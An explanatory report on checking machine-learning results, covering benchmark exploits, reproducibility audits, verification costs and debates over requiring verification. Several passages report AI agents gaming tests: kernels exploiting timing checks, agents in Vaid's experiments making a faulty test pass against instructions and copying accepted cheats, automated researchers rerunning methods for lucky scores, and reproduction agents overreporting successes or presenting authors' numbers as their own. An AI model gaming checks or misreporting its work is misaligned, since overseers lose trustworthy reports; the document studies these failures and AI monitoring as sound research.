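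The guideline works from the hardware's specifications. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion arithmetic operations.

An H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion floating-point operations a second at the precision in Stanford's example, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the numbers in and out of memory needs at least 0.029 milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the minimum is the longer time, and a kernel with a reported time below 0.138 milliseconds is not doing the full calculation. This check catches impossible scores without anyone reading the code, but it misses a kernel that skips half the work and still takes longer than the minimum. Stanford therefore recommends careful inspection of any output with a high score, and warns that new exploits appear after each repair.

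Later researchers have followed that advice. For a comparison with Sakana's archive in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026), researchers reviewed the code of the fastest kernel marked correct for each of 59 problems. If that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Sakana's loop used passing kernels as examples for new ones, so a kernel that passed because of a fault could be copied. Agents in Parameter Golf also copied invalid entries. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how such copying starts and spreads. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

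Each agent had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests it could see expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the bad test. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the bad test pass. Some agents worked in teams that shared a record of each member's code, and a program labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

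Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid found that the cause was a sentence only the teams had received, which said that work would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

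Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. This gap may somewhat overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the agents who saw one were working on problems where a teammate had already managed to cheat. In a later experiment, Vaid avoided this problem by choosing what each agent saw.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
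|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large but not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they arrived before the cheat was accepted, but when they arrived afterwards, 82% of agents still cheated.

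Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and one planted agent per network cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These groups formed as the cheating spread, so the comparison is weaker causal evidence than the planted records. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

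The experiments put agents under unusual pressure because no program could pass without cheating, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But tests that reject correct programs are common in real benchmarks, as the repairs to SciCode and SWE-bench Verified showed. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

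In 2026, Anthropic ran a loop with hidden tests and code review in which AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on this work that August in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the current leaderboard, chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result and code where the other four could build on them.

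The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each one, the program measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

It then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on a third scores 0.17, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.34. An agent therefore gained little by doing well on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

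The agents never saw the test questions, and their instructions left out one further benchmark for each failure. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten of these hidden benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also tested methods in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and most of the gains held. When agents optimized a single benchmark in a separate trial, the improvement did not carry over, which suggests that much of the transfer came from using a variety of scores.

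The comparison with people is weaker. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the 28 researchers each had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so benefits from luck. Chen and colleagues note both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

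The check on side effects was loose. It disqualified a method only if general ability fell clearly outside the margin of error, which required a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points because each test had only 200 or 300 questions. All ten winning methods reduced the model's ability to follow precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. A later trial tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but it optimized the score on the simulated conversations, so they could no longer serve as an independent test.

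AI monitors did the routine code reading because the agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them. One monitor looked for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data, and another rejected any method whose code differed materially from its short paper. The scoring program accepted only code that had passed these checks. After the runs, a scan of the agents' records flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. One of the 39 methods reached the top three of a leaderboard, but none became a reported result.

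These safeguards go well beyond what Sakana had in February 2025, and the hidden benchmarks make it unlikely that the gains came from one faulty score. The 2.4% figure is harder to interpret because it counts only the cheating that the monitors noticed. The model that wrote the code also confirmed each case, so it may have missed the same problems in both roles. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

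### More attempts and cheaper checks

Agents make attempts cheap, and with more attempts, a faulty one is more likely to rank first. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent's language model costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips. Paying a researcher to spend an hour reading each of the 150 or so methods they produce would cost $22,500.

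Reading only the winner's code would cost $150, which is money well spent because errors that raise scores are concentrated at the top of a ranking. AI can also go through material that nobody would pay a person to read. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, used an automated tool to analyze records of agents working on SWE-bench Verified. It found that some agents had used the internet access they were given for installing software to look up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

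Re-execution also becomes easier, because a loop already has everything needed to rerun an experiment. Repeating each of Karpathy's 20 kept changes once would take less than two hours on one machine and would expose most lucky results. Repeating Sakana's evaluation would have been equally easy, but the faulty kernels would have passed again. An agent can write a second scoring program that shares no code with the first, which few people had time to do by hand, but someone still has to ask for it.

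## What does independent checking find, and what does it cost?

People who search published research for errors nearly always find some. How many they find depends on which papers they chose and what they counted as an error, so none of the figures below is an error rate for machine learning or for science as a whole.

### Counting errors

In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, listed papers whose results leakage had affected. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) gives their total as 329 papers in 17 fields. They built the list from reviews in which specialists had found leakage in their own fields, so it leaves out fields nobody had checked and reviews that found no leakage. The count is good evidence that leakage is widespread, but it doesn't show how likely leakage is in a particular paper.

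In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled papers on programs that predict which parts of a piece of software contain bugs. A database search for 2019 to 2023 returned 7,375 documents, which they shuffled and read until they had about 20 relevant papers from each year. They checked these 101 papers for nine kinds of issue, five in the design of the experiment and four in the reporting. They found 427 issues, a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none.

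That is a sound estimate for one subject over five years, but an "issue" is often milder than a bug. The auditors judged the experiments from the papers and counted missing details as issues, along with faulty tests.

Some errors are visible without any code because the printed numbers contradict one another. Suppose a paper tests its program on 1,000 files, 100 of which contain bugs. The program finds 80 of the 100, and half of its alarms are correct. It must then have raised 160 alarms, 80 of them false, which leaves 820 sound files that it correctly passed. Its accuracy is

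(80 + 820) ÷ 1,000 = 90%.

If the paper reports 94%, at least one of its figures is wrong. In an earlier audit of 49 papers on defect prediction, members of the same team found demonstrable errors in 22. Destefanis and colleagues also cite a check of 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing, about 30% of which contained inconsistent figures. A reviewer could do this arithmetic in a few minutes, even when a paper's code and data are unavailable.

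People who can't get a paper's code to work often post a public report on GitHub, called an issue. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick out the issues about reproducing a paper, starting with 12,686 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. It found 7,553 such issues across 1,149 papers.

That is 9% of the papers, but the share varies for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the code. At NeurIPS 2022 it was 9% in the main program and 54% among papers presenting data sets and benchmarks. More people download the code from benchmark papers, so more people find something to complain about, and those papers are probably not six times as faulty. A paper without complaints may have no users. More than half of the complaints were classed as "silent wrong setup", in which a program runs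 normally but not in the intended configuration.

The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck social science, had teams rerun and read the code behind 110 recent papers from leading economics and political science journals. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur et al., 2024) reports that more than 85% of the papers gave the same results and about 25% contained coding errors. At least roughly one paper in ten must therefore have both reproduced its results and contained a coding error. All the journals required authors to share data and code, so the error rate may not hold where authors know that nobody will look. It may also differ for code that trains neural networks, which does different work from economists' code.

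### Twenty complaints at one conference

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, October 2026) describes an audit that gave authors a chance to respond to the findings. The organizers of STAI-X 2026 checked 36 accepted papers before publishing them. Each paper's authors filled in a checklist with the command that produced each figure or table, the expected output and running time, and anything an outsider could not rerun. An AI agent then had 30 minutes per figure or table to run the code and compare the output with the paper. A second agent reviewed the findings, and a person approved every complaint before the authors saw it.

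The agents produced fresh output for 48 of the 133 figures and tables and failed on the other 85. For 68 of the 133, the full experiment needed more time or computing power than the auditors had. Only 17 of the 85 failures led to a complaint, because authors have nothing to fix when they honestly state that an experiment takes a week or that the data are private. Three of the 48 successful runs also led to a complaint because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

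The 20 complaints went to ten teams, and one team received nine of them. Fourteen concerned missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their papers. The organizers eventually closed every complaint, but in six cases the agent recommended this after confirming only that the missing code had arrived, without a full rerun. The audit is therefore better evidence that authors will repair their code when a conference asks than of how many results were wrong.

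The agents were also inconsistent. The researchers repeated the audit three times on the 39 figures and tables from those ten papers, and the agents flagged 22, then 25, then 21 for the authors to act on. With blank checklists the counts rose to 28, 29 and 27, so the authors' explanations prevented some unnecessary complaints. But in one case an explanation hid a problem. The authors had written in a checklist that a table came from saved results, and all three agents that read this assembled the table from those results and stopped. An agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers further back and found that the code generating the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

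### AI as a reader of code

An auditor can miss faulty code or flag correct code, and can easily make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. A different Dong measured both in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (November 2026). Dong had a language model write short Python functions and kept those that passed the tests the model could see. Hidden tests then separated the faulty functions from the correct ones. An auditor model from another company read the functions without seeing the hidden tests. Dong ran similar trials on scientific programs, reports of results and tables of data.

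| Work checked | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short functions, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Short functions, 20 readings by three families of models | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code, task worded as the whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, task worded around one step, with the whole problem as context | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Reports with a consistently false result | 92% | 16% |
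| Tables of data | 46.4% | 2.9% |

A single reading of the short functions caught only 10.7% of the faulty ones, but these faults were hard to see because every function had already passed some tests. Dong also examined the 57 faulty functions that none of the first three model families had flagged. For 44 of them, two AI raters agreed that the task description did not determine which answer the hidden tests required, so a careful human reader might have missed those faults too. The two rows for scientific code cover the same programs. Some alarms in the first trial were raised because one step of a calculation did not solve the whole problem, and rewording the task roughly halved the false alarms.

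The AI auditor did better than a fixed rule when a false report agreed with its own records. In 49 of Dong's false reports, the printed number disagreed with the results file or the program's log, and an ordinary program that traced each number to its source caught all 49. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number in all three places. The tracing program caught none of these. The AI auditor caught 23, usually by working out the answer from the code, though its own calculation was wrong for two of the 23. It also flagged 12 supposedly sound reports, eight of which contained real mistakes that Dong had made while building the test.

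The auditor noticed mixed-up units in the data tables but missed all 40 tables with duplicated rows or a shuffled column of answers. Shuffled answers would ruin a training set, but a model that reads the table as text is unlikely to notice them.

False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Take the 1,000 entries in the invented animal contest, of which 20 were faulty, and an auditor with the rates in the table's first row. It flags

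20 × 0.30 = 6 faulty entries and 980 × 0.16 ≈ 157 sound ones,

so a person who followed up would find one real fault for every 27 alarms. Among the entries above 94%, where about ten were faulty and one was sound, the same auditor flags three faulty entries and seldom a sound one. A mediocre auditor is therefore useful on record claims and nearly useless on the whole field, although it still misses seven of the ten faulty leaders. Dong warns that such rates don't carry over from one setting to another, so this shows only the direction of the effect.

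Li and colleagues used their GitHub complaints to test AI agents on real research code. The agents read a paper and its code without running anything, then listed the ten problems users were most likely to report. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, exactly matched 25.4% of the actual complaints on ICLR papers and at least loosely matched 58.1%. A loose match might name the right part of the program but the wrong fault. For 89.7% of the papers, at least one of its ten guesses came close to a real complaint.

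This agent's reported false-positive rate of only 3.5% covers only problems that the original authors had since fixed. The evaluators gave the agent the repaired code and counted how often it reported the old problem again. They did not count how many of its ten guesses were wrong, and an agent that always lists ten problems will name some that don't exist.

Samsonau measured how often a checker raises false alarms when it looks for 66 specific mistakes, such as computing averages over the training and test data together. On code from published papers that Samsonau had not used to refine the checker, 54% of its alarms were correct. In an earlier set, 24% of the alarms in the most serious category, which includes leakage, were correct. A separate language model judged whether these alarms were correct, which makes both figures less reliable. On hand-labeled notebooks, the checker found every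 case of one type of leakage and no case of another, in which the training and test data overlap. It runs on a small model that fits on one graphics card, so larger models would presumably do better.

### AI as a reproducer of experiments

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave agents the more expensive job of reproducing a paper's result. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, chose one number from each as the target, and allowed up to 96 hours on an H100 chip. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers with released code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself and 15% when it had to write the code from the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of cost, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

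A failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target, and Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the agent's mistakes, different hardware or chance. In another 63, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used 29% of their allotted computing time on average, so most agents stopped long before it ran out.

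The agents' own reports were also unreliable. They reported 128 successes, but a separate language model that examined the logs confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes when only 10 of its attempts had succeeded, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 when 27 were confirmed. In nine attempts, the agent presented a number from the authors' files as its own result.

A researcher working alone did much better than 15%, reporting 162 successes in 255 attempts (64%) in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*. Salunkhe and colleagues say this effort did not use the original authors' code. The two figures come from different papers and different rules, and the researcher had no fixed limit on computing time.

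Hugging Face tried checking on a much larger scale in 2026, when it invited people with coding agents to reproduce papers accepted at ICML, another large conference. According to Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266, and 23% of the papers had at least one claim that a participant contradicted or disputed. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Accusations need checking too. Dong and colleagues recount that the organizers withdrew one after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Hugging Face told entrants in *Reproducing ICML 2026* that the organizers would read the winning logbooks themselves before awarding prizes.

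### Who reruns what

Some contests and journals require submissions to be checked. They differ in who does the checking and what happens to a result that fails.

ARC Prize runs contest entries on puzzles that the entrants have not seen, and pays only teams that publish their code. In 2024 the team with the highest score, MindsAI, chose not to publish its code, so it could not win a prize. ARC Prize also tests systems from outside the contest, such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

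Companies that enter MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware, run the tests on their own machines and submit their code and logs. Before publication, the entrants examine one another's submissions and can object to anything that breaks the rules. As competitors, they have both the knowledge and the motive to check carefully, which conference reviewers often lack.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the least time. Entrants must submit enough runs to show that their average result meets the target and isn't luck, and a new record must beat the old one on the same hardware. The rules also forbid changes to the code that loads the training and test data. That rule would have stopped the leak on the last day of Parameter Golf.

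Terminal-Bench does not let entrants extend the time limits or add memory, and it requires at least five attempts at each task. The time rule matters because some agents score much higher with more time. Entrants also submit full records of what their agents did, so an outsider can look for cheating without paying for a rerun.

Computing conferences usually offer a milder form of checking called artifact evaluation, in which volunteers try to run the code behind an accepted paper and award the paper a badge if it works. ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation* describes the process as optional for the 2026 conference. USENIX, which runs a leading conference on computer networks, says the purpose is to recognize authors' efforts publicly and improve what they release. Papers without a badge are still published, whereas at STAI-X an unresolved complaint would have kept a paper out of the proceedings.

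Software engineering conferences have evaluated artifacts for 15 years. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) credit the practice with making the field's research much more reproducible, but they say it depends on reviewers running and debugging code by hand while the number of submissions grows rapidly. They are developing an agent to do some of this work.

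The American Economic Association employs a data editor whose staff check the data and code behind a paper before one of the association's journals publishes it. Authors whose data or code fail the check must fix them, and they have a strong incentive to do so because their paper has already been conditionally accepted. When the data are confidential, the staff may be unable to rerun the analysis. The journal pays for the checks, but only for the small share of submissions that reach this stage.

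According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a leaderboard result earns a "verified" badge if the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service with a standard evaluation program. Developers can also post scores without the badge. The documentation gives no total for verified results, but Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* lists a "verified" field for every entry, so anyone can count them on a given leaderboard. The badge is good evidence that the run took place, but it doesn't protect against faults in the benchmark's answers or tests, because a run on the company's computers would repeat them.

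*Evaluation Cards* (2026) uses a less laborious method, labeling each score by who reported it. Its collection contains 101,955 results, and a score is marked first-party-only if every report of it comes from the model's developer. Readers can use the label to decide which scores most need checking, but a score reported by an outsider may also be wrong if the outsider used the same faulty scoring program as the developer.

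### The bill for Parameter Golf

OpenAI's contest shows what it would cost to rerun everything. A machine with eight H100 chips rents for about $20 an hour. A run takes about 20 minutes once setup and scoring are added to the ten minutes of training, and the rules required three runs for a record claim:

3 × 20 minutes = 1 hour, or about $20 per claim.

Rerunning all of the contest's more than 2,000 entries would have cost about $40,000, compared with about $1,220 for only the 61 entries with verified scores that Paudel and Sheshappanavar found.

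Spending $40,000 on reruns would have caught misreported scores and lucky runs, but none of the faulty caches, because those programs would have printed the same impossible numbers again. Catching the faulty caches required reading the code. Anthropic's researchers assumed that a human expert costs $150 an hour. At that rate, an hour on each entry would have cost $300,000, and an hour on each of the 61 about $9,000.

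Li and colleagues paid an average of $1.26 to have Codex with GPT-5.5 review each paper and its code. At that rate, reviewing 2,000 entries would cost about $2,500, one-sixteenth of the price of rerunning them. Codex would have missed some faults, and automated reviewers in the contest did accept a faulty cache. A purpose-built test would have been cheaper still. The organizers could have required each program to output its probabilities for all 1,024 tokens at a few hundred positions, then checked that they summed to 1 at each position. This takes almost no computing time, but somebody has to think of the error first.

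Parameter Golf was cheap to check because its models were tiny. Salunkhe and colleagues ran the smallest experiment that would support each paper's claim. They paid an average of $12.21 per attempt and $66 per confirmed reproduction, mostly for chips. At their rate of $2 per chip-hour, a run at their 96-hour limit would cost $192. The cost can also be hard to know in advance, since only 20 of the 100 papers gave enough detail to take the computing time directly from the text.

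### Which check catches which error

The errors in the earlier cases call for different checks, and no single check covers them all.

| Error | Re-execution | Reimplementation | Third-party scoring on hidden data | Code inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misprinted figure or lucky run | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Test answers in the training data | No | Only if the new version uses clean data | Yes, if the hidden data are new | Yes, if the reader also checks the data |
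| Fault in the entrant's scoring code | No, it repeats the fault | Yes, if the scoring code is new too | Yes, if the referee computes the score | Yes |
| Version chosen by its test score | No | No | Yes | Only if the code or logs record the choice |
| Code that differs from the paper | No | Only if the difference changes the score | No | Yes |
| Weak baseline | No | Yes, if the checker tunes the baseline too | No | Sometimes |
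| Fault in the benchmark's answers | No | No | No, if the referee uses the same answers | Only if someone reads the benchmark |

Re-execution detects the narrowest range of problems, although most badges and reproducibility rules require it. It is still useful because code that won't run can't be studied, and a rerun confirms that the published code produced the score.

Third-party scoring covers more, but only if the referee calculates the score from the system's raw answers. In Parameter Golf, the entrants' programs reported their own loss, so a referee who ran them on secret text would have received the same kind of impossible number.

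Reimplementation looks like the most independent check, because a second programmer writes everything again. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested how independent such programmers are. They had 27 students at two American universities work separately from the same specification, for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

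Every program was right on more than 99% of the inputs, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 130 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, and eight failed at once on two of them. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to each other made mistakes in the same places.

Agreement between two versions of a program is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and disagreement can be hard to interpret. Samsonau cites experiments by Les Hatton in the 1990s in which independent programs for the same scientific calculations started out agreeing to six significant figures and ended up agreeing to one. Such a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which program is at fault.

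AI-written reimplementations may share even more mistakes, because many models learn from much the same text. For this reason, Dong's system does not let a model audit code from its own vendor's models when the code's author is known. Using a different vendor's model does not guarantee that an audit will catch every mistake, since a person and an AI agent both overlooked the collisions in Parameter Golf's hashed caches.

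## Should results be verified before they are trusted?

Hardly anyone argues that results should go unchecked, but people disagree about whether a conference, a leaderboard or a buyer should rely on a result before someone other than its authors has verified it, and about who should pay for the verification. They disagree partly because they have different claims in mind. A customer may need only the performance claim, while a researcher who wants to extend a method also needs the description and explanation claims.

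### Arguments against a general requirement

A third party that tests a system on new data can settle the performance claim without reading any code. A customer who needs nothing more can skip further checks on the system, but the third party's own procedure still needs checking. Yang and colleagues audited nine agent set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where a third party does the scoring. Test answers could reach an agent through its training data, the web or the scoring pipeline, and the auditors could not rule out a leak in any of the 27 combinations of set-up and route. When they ran 40 web searches about tasks from one benchmark, 35 returned a page linked to the task among the top ten results.

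Another objection is that the usual check, an exact repeat of the experiment, is the weakest possible test of a result. Drummond (2009) argued this in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, in response to the many machine learning researchers who wanted authors to submit all their code and data so that anyone could run such a repeat. Drummond's example is the speed of light. In the 1670s the astronomer Ole Rømer argued that light takes time to travel, because the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on the Earth's position in its orbit. Many people preferred other explanations until 1729, when James Bradley reached the same conclusion from small shifts in the positions of stars. Repeating Rømer's observations exactly could not have ruled out those explanations. Drummond thought that rerunning code would at best catch fraud, and that fraud was too rare to justify the work.

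Soeren Sonnenburg, the first author of a paper Drummond was criticizing, replied to a short version of the argument that Drummond posted online. He wrote that he often had a hard time even replicating results. But the Parameter Golf contest supports Drummond's argument, since reruns could not have caught the faulty caches. The argument therefore counts against requiring reruns and in favor of reimplementation, which usually takes more work. It is weaker against releasing code, because people can also read the code, as they did in that contest.

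Raff and Farris (2022) argue in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* that released code can do harm. When a paper comes without code, other researchers have to implement the method themselves, so a method that works only for its authors tends to fall out of use. When they can download the code, they can use the method for years without noticing that the paper describes it wrongly. The main example is word2vec, a 2013 program that represents words as lists of numbers. Many researchers studied why it worked, but they used the original program or direct translations of it, and six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the code performs different steps from those in the paper. Raff and Farris also suspect that authors put awkward details only in the code, and that reviewers who see it run assume it does what the paper says.

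Raff and Farris call their argument an opinion and admit that they don't know how to design a good experiment to test it. Without the code, people might have abandoned word2vec instead of correcting the paper. Raff and Farris consider code valuable and don't want authors to hide it. Their argument is a good reason not to count a link to code as verification.

Sculley and colleagues put preventing leaks ahead of reproducibility when a test cannot have both. They recommend contests in which nobody could know the answers in advance. For the Konwinski Prize, the organizers froze the entries for three months, then tested them on software problems reported during that time. In CAFA 5, a contest to predict what proteins do, 1,625 teams submitted predictions before laboratories had published the answers.

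An organizer can keep the test questions secret and still require entrants to publish their programs, as ARC Prize does before it pays a winner.

Requiring verification could also slow down a field that owes much of its speed to open entry. Donoho describes a world where researchers can modify a new result within minutes of hearing about it. They couldn't do that if the result had to wait weeks for approval. Drummond warned that conferences accepting only papers with replicable experiments would give reviewers more work and publish less interesting research. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. If one expert spent a working day reading the code for each paper, the job would take over a hundred years.

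Donoho's account also supports the other side, because the speed he describes depends on authors releasing data and code that others can run. Requiring authors to release them would speed up the field, but requiring someone to approve them first would slow it down. Many papers don't yet come with both. Salunkhe and colleagues classified 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, and only 33% came with code, data and trained models. Another 44% lacked the trained models, and 13% had no code.

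Finally, defenders of the current system say people check the important results anyway, because they use them. Most papers attract little interest, so if every paper had to be checked, most of the money would go to results that nobody was going to rely on. This is a strong argument against checking everything before publication, but it depends on users finding the errors soon enough and telling others.

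### Arguments for a requirement

Users often find errors late and report them where few people look. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) collected examples in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. In 2021 researchers re-examined 16 prominent publications in reinforcement learning, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. Another researcher found that a paper's new training algorithm had been compared with a standard algorithm that was not properly tuned. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. Formal critiques can also be hard to find. One in the online journal Distill has only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes.

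Schaeffer and colleagues want reform and chose cases that support it, so their list doesn't show how long errors usually survive. One of their examples also gives a reason not to trust the first critic. Researchers who attacked a method for making image classifiers harder to fool later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

Competition concentrates errors among the highest scores, so the case for checking is strongest there and doesn't justify the same scrutiny for every other model. Luck also inflates top scores, even when the code is sound. *SOTA or Luck* (2026) examined 14 language model benchmarks and estimated that the top score was more than one percentage point too high on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, more than one model belonged in the leading group.

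Some people also act on a score before they hear of any correction. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the product. The director doesn't know that leaked answers and faulty tests may have distorted the score. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. OpenAI could withdraw its support for SWE-bench Verified, and for the replacement five months later, but a company that had already bought software because of its score on either benchmark would have found that decision harder to reverse.

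Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with a description of how people had reviewed the benchmark, what they had removed, any unstated details that the tests require, the steps taken against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a separate score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE but did not disclose the test's contents or how they were vetted.

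An audit trail would help with faults in the benchmark, like those in SciCode. It probably wouldn't expose a mistake in an entrant's code, because nobody has to read that code to write the trail. Writing the trail would take little extra work when the organizers have already audited the tasks, as OpenAI had, but Ganhotra complains that the company published its findings without the label for each task.

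Regulators and safety teams also have to worry about scores that are too low. If a laboratory tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a low score caused by a faulty test may lead it to release a dangerous model. Rivals have no reason to look for that kind of mistake, because they don't need to beat a low score. SciCode's faulty tests made strong models look weak, and a similar fault in a safety test could do the same. Regulators and safety teams therefore need someone to check the benchmark before they act on its results, because a correction after the release may come too late.

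The cost of checking is also falling. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to test how well the findings of ten papers held up under other reasonable choices of analysis. The agents cost $553 in total, with a median of $56 per paper, and worked for two to five hours on each. When Hugging Face invited people to reproduce conference papers, it offered $20 of computing credit to each of 750 participants and $4,000 in prizes. Even if participants used all the credit, that comes to less than $9 for each of the 2,226 papers they examined, not counting their time. According to Abid, they produced 6,816 logbooks, and at least one claim held up in 51% of the papers.

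Being able to check papers with little effort is a good reason to check more of them, but not to let a machine decide which ones to accept. *When AI Analysts Disagree* warns against treating its findings as automated verdicts, because agents make mistakes and a result that changes under another analysis isn't necessarily wrong.

### Rewarding the people who find errors

A conference can also encourage verification without requiring it. Raff and Farris asked for conference tracks on reproducibility in 2022, and Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a track for refutations and critiques in 2025. Reviewers for the proposed track would judge whether a critique is correct and important, the criticized authors could respond, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues think stricter review before publication is impractical, because reviewers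 are mostly unpaid and have only a few weeks, while proving that a paper has a deep flaw usually takes longer. Their coauthor Donoho, who credits the field's speed to open exchange, also thinks the field needs a better way to correct its errors.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider the objection that a conference track for critiques would attract petty or hostile submissions. They would require critiques to address a paper's central claims and avoid personal attacks. Conferences already accept some critiques in their main programs, but reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized, and a few have ties to its authors.

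NeurIPS has made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official track of its December 2026 conference in Sydney. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) acknowledges that reproducibility studies don't do well on the field's usual standard of novelty, and says that failing to reproduce a result is as valuable as confirming it. Papers must first be accepted by the journal TMLR, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, and they don't appear in the conference's proceedings. The track is too new to show whether a place in it is enough of a reward to change what researchers work on.

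### Four compromises

Several proposals would verify some results, or verify them in part. They protect different claims and send the bill to different people.

| Proposal | Performance claim | Description claim | Explanation claim | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify only record claims | Yes, if the check covers the scoring code | Yes, if someone compares the code with the paper | Only if the check includes ablations | The organizer, or the entrant through a fee or extra runs |
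| Scale the check to the surprise or the stakes | Yes, for the results that trigger a check | Only in a thorough check | Rarely | Whoever relies on the score |
| Publish unverified scores with a mark | No, but readers know it is unsecured | No | No | The organizer pays a little, and entrants pay to earn a verified label |
| Return to referees with hidden data | Yes, if the data don't leak | No | No | The organizer or a sponsor |

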